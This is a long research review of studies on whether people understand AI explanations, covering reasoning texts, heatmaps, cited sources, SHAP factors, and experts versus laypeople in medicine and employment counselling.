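With the matching methods, people often did not see the resemblance that the model had calculated. Participants' ratings of how similar two image parts were had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores. Yet across the studies, participants rated their understanding of the method at 3.8 out of 5 after the task. This rating fell to 3.5 when they learned how they had scored on it, much as people rate their understanding of a zip lower after trying to explain how it works.

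### Deleting a sentence from reasoning text

Reasoning text seems easier to follow than a heatmap because it reads like a person working through a problem. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested whether readers can tell which earlier sentence affected a later one.

They used two open models, DeepSeek-R1 (the 0528 version, with 671 billion parameters) and Qwen3-32B, to solve 15 school maths problems. Both models solved all of them. This produced 30 reasoning texts, which the researchers divided into sentences. They then proceeded as follows:

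1. Choose a target sentence.
2. Delete one earlier sentence and leave all the others in place.
3. Have the model write the target sentence again, always taking the most probable next word so that chance plays no part.
4. Have another language model rate how similar the old and new sentences are in meaning. A rating of 2 or lower counts as a change, and 8 or higher as no change. The researchers discarded the cases in between.

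In symbols, let q be the problem, s₁ to sₙ the sentences of the reasoning text, and M the sentence the model writes next. An earlier sentence s_c affects the target sentence s_t if

M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1}) differs in meaning from M(q, s₁ … s_{t−1} without s_c)

Readers saw the problem and the reasoning text up to the target sentence, with four earlier sentences marked. Only one of the four would change the target sentence if deleted. As a hint, readers also saw how the changed sentence would begin.

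One problem is about James, who runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and asks how many metres he runs in total. The target sentence is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The four options are:

- A: a remark that James is doing sprints
- B: a restatement of the problem, including the 60 metres
- C: "Hmm, let me break this down step by step."
- D: a proposal to understand the components first

The correct answer is C. Without it, the model starts a sentence about what it should find first. The hint points to C because the new sentence is about planning and doesn't contain a different distance. A reader who wonders where the 60 metres came from will choose B, but the model still writes the same sentence without B because the figure is also in the problem.

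The 80 participants were native English speakers with university degrees, and the best performers earned a bonus. Each answered the same 50 questions, taking an average of 52 seconds per question. They got 29.0% right, compared with 25% for guessing, and individual scores ranged from 12% to 48%. Agreement among participants was a poor sign that they were right. On 25 of the questions, at least half of them chose the same sentence, and that choice was correct on 10 (40%, though the abstract gives 42%).

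Experience with AI made no measurable difference to accuracy. The 68 people who already knew about reasoning text scored 29%, and the 12 who did not scored 30%. Accuracy was also unrelated to how often people used AI, whether they had a scientific or technical background, or how long they spent on a question. However, the test was poorly suited to comparing groups because nearly everyone scored close to chance. People who use AI often also don't necessarily know how models work, and the study did not recruit specialists.

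Participants seem to have differed in skill or strategy, so Levy and colleagues go slightly too far in describing the failure as universal. Chance alone would have produced a standard deviation of about 6.4 percentage points if everyone had been equally good at the task, but the actual figure was 8.6. Participants got 37.8% right on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning texts but only 20.9% on Qwen3's. The lower score is worse than guessing, which suggests that the wrong options attracted them. There were only 50 questions, so a different selection could have changed either average considerably.

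### What the deletion test counts as a cause

The test's main weakness, which the sprint example also shows, is that it can miss information the model needs when that information appears twice. The 60 metres appear in both the problem and sentence B, so deleting B alone changes nothing. If the researchers had removed the figure from both places, the model could hardly have written the target sentence. A reader who picks B has therefore correctly identified information the model needs, but the answer counts as wrong.

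The test can also exaggerate a sentence's importance. Suppose the model is 51% likely to continue with one sentence and 49% likely to continue with another. Deleting a few words might reverse those figures, and because the researchers always took the most probable continuation, this tiny shift would look like a complete change. This may have happened in one of their questions. After a model has calculated that 16 glasses cost $64, it writes "Wait, is that right?" Most readers thought this depended on an earlier calculation of the discounted price, but it depended on the opening words "Okay, let's see." Without them, the model would have gone on to state the total.

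Neither the sprint question nor the glasses question tests whether the deleted sentence affected the model's final answer. In the sprint question, the model answers that James runs 540 metres whether it lists the facts first or makes a plan. In another question, deleting a sentence only makes the model multiply 16 by 0.25 instead of dividing it by 4.

Other researchers measure a sentence's importance by having the model continue the reasoning many times. For *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) generated 100 continuations from each point in a reasoning text. They compared the final answers that followed a given sentence with those that followed a sentence with a different meaning. If 80 continuations were right with the original sentence and only 30 without it, the sentence would clearly matter. They used a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 on hard maths problems.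 Sentences that made a plan or expressed doubt about earlier steps affected the answers more than calculations did. This fits the sprint example, where the decisive sentence announced a plan.

Bogdan and colleagues also blocked the model's access to one sentence at a time and measured the effect on later sentences. The results had an average correlation of 0.20 with those from repeated continuations, or 0.34 for sentences close together. They consider this substantial, because the two methods capture partly different effects and the continuations are noisy. But in a test of human readers, the "correct" sentence depends a good deal on which method the researchers choose.

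Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found in *Thought Branches* that when an idea is removed from a model's reasoning text, the model often expresses it again later, so they kept generating new continuations until the idea did not reappear. They also found that adding sentences written by hand or taken from elsewhere had small and unstable effects on the models' decisions, while adding sentences the model had generated at that point had larger effects. A text with a sentence cut out may be similarly unlike anything the model would write, so the model's reaction to it may be weak evidence of how the model normally works.

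These objections limit what the 29% means, but they don't fully account for it. Levy and colleagues told participants the exact question and gave them a hint, and most still could not predict the effect of a deletion. Saying that a model wrote one sentence because of another is roughly a claim about what would happen if the other sentence were deleted, though a reader can look for arithmetic mistakes without making such a claim.

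### Finding mistakes and coping with length

People can be good at finding mistakes even when they disagree about which steps mattered. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed GPT-5's reasoning to 50 people in six formats. Participants' agreement on which step led most directly to the answer ranged from 0.11 to 0.37, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But when the researchers planted an error in ordinary step-by-step reasoning, participants found the step containing it 95.5% of the time.

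Participants found the error only 57.1% of the time when the reasoning stated a plan and then carried it out, although this was the most popular format. They also raised more false alarms with some of the structured formats. The rate was 20.8% for one that split the problem into smaller ones, compared with 7.7% for ordinary steps. Each person judged one problem per format, so these rates probably represent about 5 false alarms in 24 cases and 2 in 26, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

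The reasoning in that study averaged fewer than four steps, whereas the texts that Bogdan and colleagues analysed averaged 144 sentences. For *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users how they cope with such long texts. Some checked whether the initial plan was reasonable, some went to the key assumptions or results, and one looked for repetition as a sign of trouble. Several complained that the texts were too long and had no summary. Four could not trace conclusions back to their premises when the model corrected itself or changed direction. Some gave up trying to judge the text on its own and checked its claims with a web search. A sample of nine is too small to show how common these habits are. Many ordinary users also never see the full text, because products such as ChatGPT often summarise it or hide parts of it.

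People rate summaries of a model's reasoning as easier to follow than the original text. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) had groups of 25 people rate different versions of the reasoning for the same five questions. DeepSeek-R1's original text scored 3.46 out of 5 for whether people could follow each step, while a summary by GPT-4o-mini scored 4.54. Ratings of mental demand were 4.65 for the original and 2.87 for the summary. People also rated the summary highly for helping them understand why the model reached its conclusion, although a different model had written the summary. The study did not test whether they actually understood. Felder (2025), in *ReTrace*, did test comprehension, and found that people understood visualised reasoning text more accurately than the raw version.

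Bhambri and colleagues also trained four smaller Llama and Qwen models on the different versions. Three of the four were most accurate when trained on the original DeepSeek-R1 text, even though people had found that version the hardest to read.

### Right answers after invalid reasoning

It is hard to test whether a correct answer means the reasoning before it was sound when that reasoning is ordinary text, because no program can reliably check every sentence. In *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces*, Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues (2026) therefore used artificial maths problems for which a program can determine exactly which quantities each step should use. They trained small models similar to GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, on valid solutions of up to 15 operations and then gave them longer problems.

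On problems with 15 operations, only 0.5% of the correct answers followed invalid reasoning, compared with 31.6% (750 of 2,376) on problems with 23 operations. In 384 of those 750 cases, the text was well formed and the arithmetic was right. The mistake was usually that a step used the wrong quantity, which a reader could notice only by comparing the step with the problem.

In one problem about the organs of animals in a salt marsh, such a mistake leaves the answer unchanged. One step should add the number of salivary glands in each manatee, which is 21, to another number. The marsh also contains 21 manatees, so a text that adds the number of manatees instead gets the same total, even though the step makes no sense. Someone who checked only the sums and the final answer would miss the mistake.

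Puduppully and colleagues also trained models on deliberately damaged reasoning. One group learned from solutions with the words and symbols scrambled in roughly the first 30% of the sentences. These models learned to write scrambled text that nobody could have followed, and none of it passed the program's checks. The text still helped them solve 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for models that wrote no reasoning.

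Another group of models learned from solutions to unrelated problems and still answered 82% of problems within the training range correctly. However, most of the correct answers were on short problems, and models without any reasoning text scored 88%.

Puduppully and colleagues warn against extrapolating from such small models to the most advanced models. An invalid text also doesn't prove that the model's internal computation was invalid. The models had seen only valid solutions in the main experiment and had no incentive to hide anything, so the invalid reasoning arose simply because the problems were longer than those in training.

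## Comparisons of users with different expertise

Domain expertise may help people notice that an AI's answer is wrong, while AI expertise may help them notice that an explanation doesn't mean what it seems to mean. However, many studies record job titles or years of practice instead of testing what people know, which makes it easy to confuse knowledge with seniority.

### Knowledge of AI

Few studies directly compare people with and without AI expertise. *Human-centered Explainable AI* (2020) describes a case study in which people with technical knowledge of computing perceived explanations differently from others, particularly in their confidence and in how understandable they found the explanations.

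In *The Who in XAI*, Ehsan, Passi and colleagues (2024) compared people with and without an AI background. Participants saw robots explain their actions in sentences or with bare numbers. Both groups placed unwarranted faith in the numbers, but for different reasons. People with an AI background associated numbers with logical reasoning and thought they could use them to diagnose the robot, even when they couldn't tell what the numbers meant. People without that background tended to take numbers they couldn't understand as a sign of intelligence.

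These findings concern perceptions, so they don't show that either group would have made worse decisions. They do suggest that AI expertise can mislead, because experts know such numbers usually mean something and may assume they could work out the meaning if they had to. Data scientists make similar mistakes with the attribution tools they use at work.

Teaching doctors about AI may not protect them from its errors either. Chanda and colleagues cite a 2026 randomised trial by Qazi and colleagues, in which flawed suggestions from a language model made physicians less accurate even though they had received AI-literacy training. The training may still have reduced the harm.

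Medical specialists can also overestimate how well they understand AI output. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* (Ud Din, Kemna et al., 2026) describes a test of six types of output with 27 ophthalmologists, who often thought they understood the output better than they did.

### The same people on familiar and unfamiliar subjects

Experts and novices may differ in age, education and motivation as well as knowledge, so comparing them may not isolate the effect of expertise. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, avoided this problem by testing the same 96 people on familiar and unfamiliar material.

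Native English speakers living in the United States, Britain or Ireland judged whether a model had read handwritten digits correctly. Some digits were familiar Arabic numerals, and others were in the script of Kannada, an Indian language. Each reading came with three similar images from the model's training data as an explanation. Participants had seen the standard form of every digit before they started. For each script, the researchers selected 12 correct readings and 9 wrong ones, so errors were much more common than in normal use, where the model was about 96% accurate.

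| | Familiar digits | Unfamiliar digits |
|---|---|---|
| Correct readings recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Wrong readings recognised as wrong | 77% | 43% |
| Time spent on a correct reading | 11.5 seconds | 13.3 seconds |
| Time spent on a wrong reading | 15.4 seconds | 15.4 seconds |
| Helpfulness of the examples, correct readings (1 to 5) | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness of the examples, wrong readings (1 to 5) | 3.49 | 3.71 |

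The percentages appear to leave out ratings in the middle of the scale, so among people who gave other ratings, more accepted the model's errors on unfamiliar digits than caught them. They spent no longer on these errors than on errors on familiar digits, and they found the accompanying examples at least as helpful. Their trust in the system didn't differ significantly between the two scripts.

People who knew the digits still accepted some obvious errors. Ford and Keane describe an earlier experiment by Kenny and colleagues in which similar examples made people judge wrong readings of familiar digits less harshly, although they still recognised the readings as wrong. Ford and Keane showed everyone the examples, so they can't tell whether these helped or hurt. The gap in knowledge was also extreme. Some participants had read the script since childhood and others had first seen it a few minutes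 earlier, and two doctors will rarely differ that much.

In *Are Explanations Helpful?*, Wang and Yin (2021) tested whether four forms of explanation helped laypeople to understand the AI model assisting them, recognise when it was uncertain and trust it appropriately. The study used two tasks: predicting whether a defendant would reoffend, which people felt they knew something about, and predicting what type of trees covered a piece of land, which they felt they knew little about. On the reoffending task, feature attributions achieved more of the three aims than the other forms did. On the forest task, many of the explanations achieved none. The tasks also differ in other ways, so familiarity may not fully explain the different results.

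Ford and Keane describe an experiment by Dikmen and Burns in which non-experts made investments with an AI assistant that was sometimes wrong. The researchers also told one group why particular factors mattered. This group made fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice, and trusted the assistant less. A little subject knowledge seems to have given them grounds for disagreeing with it.

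### Laypeople reading radiology reports

*Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* (Genc, Ahsen and Zhang, 2025) reports an experiment that measured both health knowledge and AI knowledge in 4,302 online workers in the United States. Each person read a sentence from a radiology report, such as "No evidence of erosion in the incus and malleus" (two small bones in the ear), and decided whether it described something normal or abnormal. Some had no AI help, some saw an AI's prediction, and some also saw which words the prediction depended on most, such as "normal" and "clear". The researchers combined three people's answers for each sentence by majority vote.

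Among people who saw predictions, those who rated their own health knowledge higher were more accurate. Each extra point on the five-point scale, averaged over the three people, was associated with 1.9 times the odds of a correct answer. Each extra point of self-rated AI knowledge was associated with 0.85 times the odds (95% confidence interval about 0.57 to 1.28), so AI knowledge may have helped slightly or hurt, but it is unlikely to have helped as much as health knowledge.

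Both measures are rough. Genc and colleagues say their measure probably captures how comfortable people are with AI rather than whether they understand how it makes predictions. They also tested only whether people with more health knowledge gave more correct answers, not whether they benefited more from the explanations.

The explanations themselves improved accuracy, mainly on sentences that the group without AI had misjudged. When the AI was right about such a sentence, accuracy was 88.9% with an explanation and 76.4% without one. When the AI was wrong, accuracy was 50% with an explanation and 25% without. Genc and colleagues describe this as people correcting their first impressions, but they never recorded the first impressions of people who saw predictions, so the result only shows that explanations helped with difficult sentences.

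The result is still unusual, because explanations often make an AI's errors harder to catch. The likely reason is that some of these explanations were visibly bad. When the AI was wrong, it sometimes gave words such as "left" or "canal" as signs of an abnormality, and people can tell without medical training that "left" is not a symptom.

According to the abstract, explanations helped more when the model's confidence was high, but in the paper's regression they clearly helped when its confidence was low and barely helped when it was high.

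### Heatmaps for neurosurgeons

Specialists can draw on much more knowledge when they interpret an explanation, but the explanation has to contain something they can assess. In *Evaluating the Clinical Utility of Artificial Intelligence Assistance and its Explanation*, Jin, Fatehi and colleagues (2024) asked 35 Canadian neurosurgeons, 21 of them still in training, to decide whether the brain tumour in each of 25 MRI scans was a lower-grade glioma or a glioblastoma, the most aggressive grade. They answered first on their own, then after seeing an AI's prediction, and again after seeing a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the prediction.

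The surgeons' average accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% with the heatmap as well. On average, they got about 1.3 more of the 25 scans right with the prediction. The heatmap added another 0.2, which could easily be due to chance. The AI alone was right on 22 of the 25 scans (88.0%). The surgeons changed their answers only when the AI disagreed with them, and Jin and colleagues conclude that the surgeons improved mainly by becoming more like the AI.

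The researchers had compared 16 explanation methods and chosen the one that best reflected the model's computation, so a poor method does not obviously explain the result. But a heatmap shows only where the model found something important, not what it found or why this suggests one grade rather than another. The surgeons' agreement with the heatmaps was also not a reliable guide to whether the AI was right. For two of the four scans published as examples, the heatmaps fitted the surgeons' own judgment fairly well, with average ratings of 7.3 and 6.7 out of 10, but the AI was right about only the first tumour.

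Ud Din and colleagues report that 31% of the changes surgeons made after seeing a heatmap were for the worse. There were only two possible answers, so the other 69% were improvements. At that rate, only about 15 or 20 changes in some 760 readings would produce the small net gain, so the heatmaps seem to have had little influence of any kind.

The study has three limitations. It included only surgeons who had scored above 55% on their own, which raises the starting accuracy. Six of the 35 dropped out before the end. Each surgeon saw only three scans on which the AI was wrong, too few to measure how well the heatmaps helped surgeons notice its errors.

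### Prescribing with an AI's advice

*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023) allows a comparison of doctors at different stages of their careers. In the study, 86 intensive-care doctors each saw 16 cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and chose doses of fluids and of a drug that raises blood pressure. In some cases they had only the patient's data. In others they also saw what other doctors had prescribed, an AI's recommended doses, or those recommendations with a list of the most important inputs.

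When doctors saw the AI's recommendation, the average fluid dose shifted by 90 millilitres an hour compared with when they saw only the patient's data. When they also saw an explanation, the shift was 85 millilitres an hour. The results for the other drug were similar, so the explanation had no measurable additional effect.

Years of experience had almost no relation to how closely doctors followed the AI. For fluids, the correlation was practically zero. For the blood-pressure drug, more experienced doctors prescribed slightly closer to the AI's dose, but experience accounted for less than 1% of the variation. Nagendran and colleagues call this result non-significant, although its p-value was 0.047, just below the usual threshold of 0.05. Even so, the study tested two drugs and made several other comparisons, so one p-value this close to the threshold is weak evidence.

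Doctors who rated the explanations as useful were no more likely to follow the explained recommendations. Some doctors complained that the inputs listed in the explanations made no physiological sense. The right dose for sepsis is often uncertain, so the study had no correct answers and cannot show whether experienced doctors were better at judging when to follow the AI.

### Learning from patients' outcomes

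Experts might also be better at learning from results when an AI keeps making mistakes. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) tested this with an invented disease, so that no physician knew more about it than any other. An AI labelled 30 patients as highly sensitive to a new drug and 30 as having low sensitivity. For each patient, physicians decided whether to give the drug and immediately learned whether the patient had recovered.

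The labels were meaningless. In the first experiment, with 105 physicians, 70% of patients recovered with the drug and 20% without it, regardless of their label. Physicians then rated the drug's effectiveness from 0 to 100. The correct rating was 50, the difference between the two recovery rates. In the second experiment, with 118 other physicians, 70% recovered with or without the drug, so the correct rating was 0.

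| | Labelled high sensitivity | Labelled low sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drug: patients treated | 89% | 56% |
| Effective drug: rated effectiveness | 69.5 | 51.0 |
| Useless drug: patients treated | 78% | 37% |
| Useless drug: rated effectiveness | 67.6 | 47.2 |

In the first experiment, the physicians' own treatment choices made the AI's labels look right. At these treatment rates, about 19 of the 30 patients labelled highly sensitive would have recovered, compared with about 14 of the others, simply because more of the first group got the drug. Counting recoveries by label would therefore have seemed to confirm the labels. To find the mistake, physicians had to compare patients who had received the same treatment but had different labels.

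This cannot explain the second experiment, in which about 21 patients in each category would have recovered whatever the physicians did. In both experiments, the ratings for patients labelled highly sensitive were close to 70, the percentage of treated patients who recovered. Many physicians may therefore have judged the drug by how often treated patients recovered and neglected those who recovered without it. People make the same omission when they grow more confident after drawing a worthless bead.

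Some deference to the AI was reasonable. Vinas and colleagues told the physicians nothing about how the AI worked, and in practice such a system might have learned from far more than 60 patients. As Vinas and colleagues point out, doctors also learn to follow established classification systems unless they have a strong reason not to. Even the belief in the useless drug had some basis, since calling a patient highly sensitive to a drug implies that it works. But the physicians had each treated about 35 patients and left 25 untreated, with the same recovery rate in both groups, which was enough evidence to doubt a strong effect.

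The same researchers had earlier found this pattern in members of the public. Physicians and laypeople took part in separate experiments, so the results don't show that the two groups were equally misled, but they also don't suggest that medical training solved the problem. The labels came without explanations, and a bad explanation might have made some physicians suspicious.

### Physicians and cited sources

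A citation lets physicians use their knowledge more directly than a heatmap does, because they can read the passage and judge whether it supports the answer. Chanda and colleagues tested this with CORA, their assistant for dermatologists, which in this experiment used the language model Llama-4 Scout. The 46 participants worked in dermatology in 21 countries, and 20 had at least ten years' experience after their specialist training. Each answered 16 multiple-choice questions alone. They then saw CORA's answer and the passages it cited, rated whether each passage contained enough information to support the answer, and gave a final answer.

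Physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw CORA's answers with citations, and it rose at every level of experience. Across 736 decisions, they corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. Some of the gain may have come from considering the questions a second time, because the study had no group that did only that. It also had no group that saw CORA's answers without citations, so how much the citations contributed is unknown.

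Overall, RAIR was 64.3% and RSR was 64.6%. These averages conceal large differences:

| Physician's judgment of the citations | RAIR: switched to CORA's right answer | RSR: kept their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA's answer | 93 of 121 (76.9%) | 8 of 23 (34.8%) |
| None supports CORA's answer | 17 of 50 (34.0%) | 23 of 25 (92.0%) |

Physicians who thought a citation supported a wrong answer usually gave up their own correct answer. The difference in RSR is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain because the two groups contain only 23 and 25 decisions. The 95% confidence interval for the 34.8% is 17.2% to 52.6%.

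More importantly, Chanda and colleagues didn't assign supportive and unsupportive citations at random. Each physician judged the support after seeing CORA's answer. A physician who already doubted their own answer might have read the cited passage generously and switched, while one who felt certain might have read it harshly and stayed. The rating would then correlate with the decision without causing it. The researchers asked physicians to judge the support separately from whether the answer was correct, but people can't always do this. They acknowledge that their evidence is observational, yet elsewhere they claim that displaying citations made wrong answers look well founded.

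A causal effect is plausible, though. Chanda and colleagues cite an experiment by Ding and colleagues in which citations increased people's trust in a language model's answers even when the researchers had chosen the citations at random. But those participants were not experts, and people who trust an answer more may not change a medical decision because of it.

The published counts can also be used to calculate how well the physicians' ratings distinguished CORA's right answers from its wrong ones. CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. Physicians judged at least one citation supportive in about 81% of the cases where CORA was right and 50% of those where it was wrong. Support was therefore weak evidence that an answer was right, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. CORA was right in 92% of the cases where physicians saw support and 73% of those where they saw none.

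Physicians who rated the same passage often disagreed about whether it supported the answer, even though the system highlighted the relevant sentences for them. This highlighting made the experiment easier than practice in one respect.

Switching to CORA's answer when it was supported was nevertheless usually the right choice. In the 144 cases where the physician and CORA disagreed, only one of them was right and the physician saw support for CORA's answer, CORA was right 121 times. Always switching in these cases would have gained 121 right answers and lost 23. The physicians gained 93 and lost 15. The low RSR was therefore partly a result of a sensible policy, although the losses would outweigh the gains if they concerned the most dangerous diseases.

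RAIR and RSR leave out the 44 cases in which the physician and CORA were both wrong at the start, though not always with the same answer. The physicians corrected none of these cases, and in 23 of them they judged that a citation supported CORA's wrong answer. Error recovery, which includes these cases, was therefore 31 out of 92 (34%), compared with an RSR of 64.6%.

### Which abilities protect a reader

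Seniority did little to prevent errors in any of these studies. It barely affected how closely intensive-care doctors followed an AI, and in Rosenbacke's melanoma data the most experienced clinicians were especially likely to give up correct diagnoses. The property experts who overgeneralised from SHAP values were also highly experienced. Experience may still have benefits that went undetected, because few of the studies measured how senior and junior people responded when the AI was wrong.

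Knowledge of the particular subject helps more. Nagendran and colleagues describe a study of chest X-rays in which specialists in reading them rejected bad AI advice considerably more often than other doctors did, though they still sometimes followed it. In another study they describe, only 10% of 50 general practitioners correctly disagreed with wrong AI advice about a skin problem. General practitioners have plenty of medical training, but most have seen far fewer skin diseases than a dermatologist has. This protection is limited to the subject a person knows. Ford and Keane cite research in which fingerprint experts were better than novices at matching prints but no better with upside-down faces.

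Explanations may also help users less when they already know the subject. In the X-ray research by Gaube and colleagues, explanations improved the accuracy of non-specialists but not of specialists. This fits the expertise reversal effect found among trainee electricians.

AI expertise helps with a different problem, interpreting the explanation itself. A neurosurgeon who understood exactly how the heatmap worked would have known what the colours meant and could have avoided reading too much into them, but would still have needed medical evidence to tell whether the tumour was a glioblastoma.

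Whether people can check a claim depends on the explanation as well as their expertise. Laypeople could tell that "left" isn't a sign of disease, but even neurosurgeons could check little in a patch of colour. Checking a claim against a source is harder, and dermatologists thought the sources supported half of CORA's wrong answers. People who have the right information must also make the right comparison. The physicians who tested the useless drug only needed to compare the recovery rates of treated and untreated patients, which requires no knowledge of pharmacology.

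No experiment has yet properly separated knowing the subject from knowing how to check evidence. Chanda and colleagues propose pairing right and wrong answers with passages that prove the answer, merely match its topic or contradict it, and including a group that sees no citations. If specialists and other doctors took part, and were tested on how well they judge passages before seeing any AI answer, the results would show which ability does more to stop people from accepting a wrong answer.

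## Interviews, usage records and a field experiment

In most of the studies so far, people judged cases that researchers had chosen or invented, and little depended on their answers. Other researchers have watched professionals use AI in their jobs, asked clinicians what they want from explanations, and recorded what people do with chatbots. This work is closer to ordinary use, but it often can't show whether people were right. One exception is an experiment in a European public employment service, where the researchers waited to find out what happened to each jobseeker.

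### Counsellors predicting unemployment

When someone registers with the service, a counsellor has to rate the person's risk of staying unemployed for a year or more as low, medium or high. *The Duet of Representations and How Explanations Exacerbate It* (Wan, Belo and colleagues, 2024) reports a field experiment in which a model suggested these ratings to counsellors at six job centres from October 2019 to June 2020. At three centres, picked at random, 79 counsellors also saw the six factors that mattered most according to SHAP. For a high rating, these were the six that raised the predicted risk most. The 77 counsellors at the other centres saw only the rating and a risk score. All the counsellors could keep the model's rating or replace it with their own.

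The researchers wanted to know what happens when a displayed factor contradicts what counsellors believe. They inferred these beliefs from the group that saw no explanations, by estimating which facts about a jobseeker made counsellors raise or lower the model's rating. The model and the counsellors differed notably on college education, which the model tended to treat as a sign of higher risk, while counsellors tended to lower graduates' ratings.

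In December 2021, the researchers collected data on who had become long-term unemployed. They counted a final rating of "high" as correct if the person had become long-term unemployed, and a rating of "low" or "medium" as correct otherwise. Among the 5,728 jobseekers whom the model rated as high risk, explanations reduced the accuracy of the final ratings by about 14 percentage points when college education was one of the six factors, and by about 3.5 points when it was not. The difference of 10.4 points (95% confidence interval roughly 4.5 to 16.3) is the estimated harm from displaying the conflict.

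Most of the harm occurred when counsellors overrode the model. The published regression makes it possible to calculate how much less accurate they were when they replaced a high rating than when they kept one, for jobseekers with similar risk scores:

| | Rating only | Rating and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| College education not among the six factors | 43 points less accurate | 39 points less accurate |
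| College education among the six factors | 16 points less accurate | 28 points less accurate |

Overriding a high rating was usually a mistake. But counsellors without explanations lost much less accuracy when they did so for these graduates, so their belief about college education may have contained some useful information. Counsellors with explanations lost part of this advantage. The comparison is rough, because the explanations may also have changed which ratings counsellors overrode.

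Wan and colleagues attribute the harm to how counsellors direct their attention. For a 58-year-old graduate who receives a social integration subsidy, for example, age and the subsidy are good reasons for a high risk rating. A counsellor who sees "college education" listed among the factors that raise her risk may find this absurd, focus mainly on it and lower the rating, neglecting the other two factors.

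This explanation is plausible, but nobody measured what counsellors looked at or thought about. A reason that seemed absurd could instead have made them distrust the whole rating without distracting them. Asking counsellors afterwards which facts they remembered about the jobseeker would help distinguish the two explanations.

The property experts gave less weight to SHAP values that contradicted them. If the counsellors had treated the entry for college education in the same way, it should have done little harm. But they did worse than counsellors who never saw it, probably because they had a different decision to make. The property experts had to decide how much a balcony or a district was worth, so they could reject one SHAP value and keep the others. The counsellors had to accept or reject a single rating based on 95 inputs, and an objection to one input may have led them to reject a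 conclusion that the rest supported.

The experiment shows that explanations made professionals less accurate about real people over several months of normal work, which a laboratory study cannot show. It does not show that every conflict is harmful. It tested only one conflicting belief, about college education, and the jobseekers were looking for work partly during the Covid-19 pandemic, when old beliefs about who finds a job may have been unusually poor guides. Wan and colleagues point out that a conflict could improve decisions if the human has information that the model lacks. The randomisation was also coarse. There are only 20 ways to choose three centres out of six, so even the most extreme difference between the two groups of centres could arise by chance in one assignment out of 20. Comparing cases within each centre reduces this problem but doesn't remove it.

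Wan and colleagues analysed the same experiment in 2022 but examined confidence, which counsellors rated from 1 to 5, instead of accuracy. They identified seven facts that best predicted the counsellors' final ratings, including age and the subsidy, and counted how many appeared among the six displayed factors. Seeing explanations, compared with not seeing them, increased confidence by 0.28 points more when at least four of the seven facts appeared than when none did. The difference was only 0.03 points when cases with at least four were compared with cases with up to two.

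The gain in confidence from a matching explanation was therefore usually small. The measure of matching is also imperfect, because counsellors saw the model's ratings before making their final ones, so the seven facts partly reflect the model's reasoning.

### What clinicians want from explanations

Clinicians usually say that they want explanations. In *Assessing the communication gap between AI models and healthcare professionals* (2022), Wysocki, Davies and colleagues asked 23 doctors, nurses and other health professionals about a tool that recommends whether to admit a cancer patient with Covid-19 to hospital. Twenty-one considered an explanation of each recommendation important. The participants then judged five invented patients with the tool's recommendation and score, and five more with an explanation as well, made up of SHAP bars and a chart comparing the patient with earlier ones.

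The explanations had no statistically significant effect on participants' satisfaction, their trust in the tool or how well they felt they understood it. Thirteen of the 23 reported no change in their understanding of when and why it went wrong, and four reported understanding this less well. The study could have missed modest improvements because the group was so small. Even so, the answers show that a general wish for explanations is a poor guide to whether a particular one will help.

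Wysocki and colleagues also suggest that the clinicians used explanations to justify decisions they had already made. They did not observe this directly. They cite Bauer and colleagues' experiments and point to the time people took, for which the medians were:

| | Followed the tool | Went against the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and score | 48 seconds | 61 seconds |
| With an explanation as well | 38 seconds | 84 seconds |

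People who followed the tool were quicker when they had an explanation. They may have glanced at it, felt reassured and moved on. But everyone saw the explained cases last, after practising on five patients, so practice could also explain the speed. The researchers also didn't ask for a decision before showing the recommendation, so they can't know whether anyone had already made one. The longer time for going against the tool could be due to chance, and people have good reason to think longer before rejecting advice.

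For two of the patients, the tool wrongly recommended discharge because it considered only Covid-19 and ignored dangerous complications of cancer treatment. Fifteen of the 23 participants followed the wrong advice about one patient, which came without an explanation, and 11 followed it about the other, which came with one. The explanation may have helped, but the second patient may also have been easier to judge, and a difference of four people is too small to show whether the explanation made a difference.

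Interviews let clinicians explain their reasons at more length. For *The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts*, Rahman, Delaforce and colleagues (2026) interviewed 14 doctors and nurses from Australian intensive-care units about a tool that warns up to eight hours in advance that a patient may deteriorate. Twelve indicated that they would trust such a tool more if it fitted their own way of thinking about the patient, and seven wanted explanations that matched that thinking. Four saw value in a plausible explanation that might support or challenge their view.

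The interviewers also showed the clinicians pairs of explanations that disagreed. In one case, the first method gave the vital sign that had set off the hospital's alarm as the main factor, and the second method left it out. The clinicians were not very concerned, as long as the alert itself was right. One senior nurse would take any alert seriously and examine the patient even if the explanation was poor.

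This attitude is sensible for an alert whose main purpose is to bring someone to the bedside. It would be riskier if the explanation determined the treatment, because two conflicting lists of factors could point to different illnesses. Every alert in the interviews was also correct, so the clinicians never faced a false alarm with a convincing explanation. Preferring explanations that fit their own view of the patient could do the most harm in that situation.

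Rahman and colleagues conclude that junior staff need more explanation, and that explanation matters less as people gain experience and get to know a tool. This agrees with the expertise reversal effect, but the interviews are weak evidence for it. Only two of the 14 interviewees said that experience affects the need for explanations. One was a senior nurse talking about junior colleagues, and only three of the 14 were juniors. None had used this kind of AI-based tool at work, and the researchers interviewed each person only once, so the decline over time is a prediction. Comparisons of juniors' and seniors' accuracy are better evidence about who needs help.

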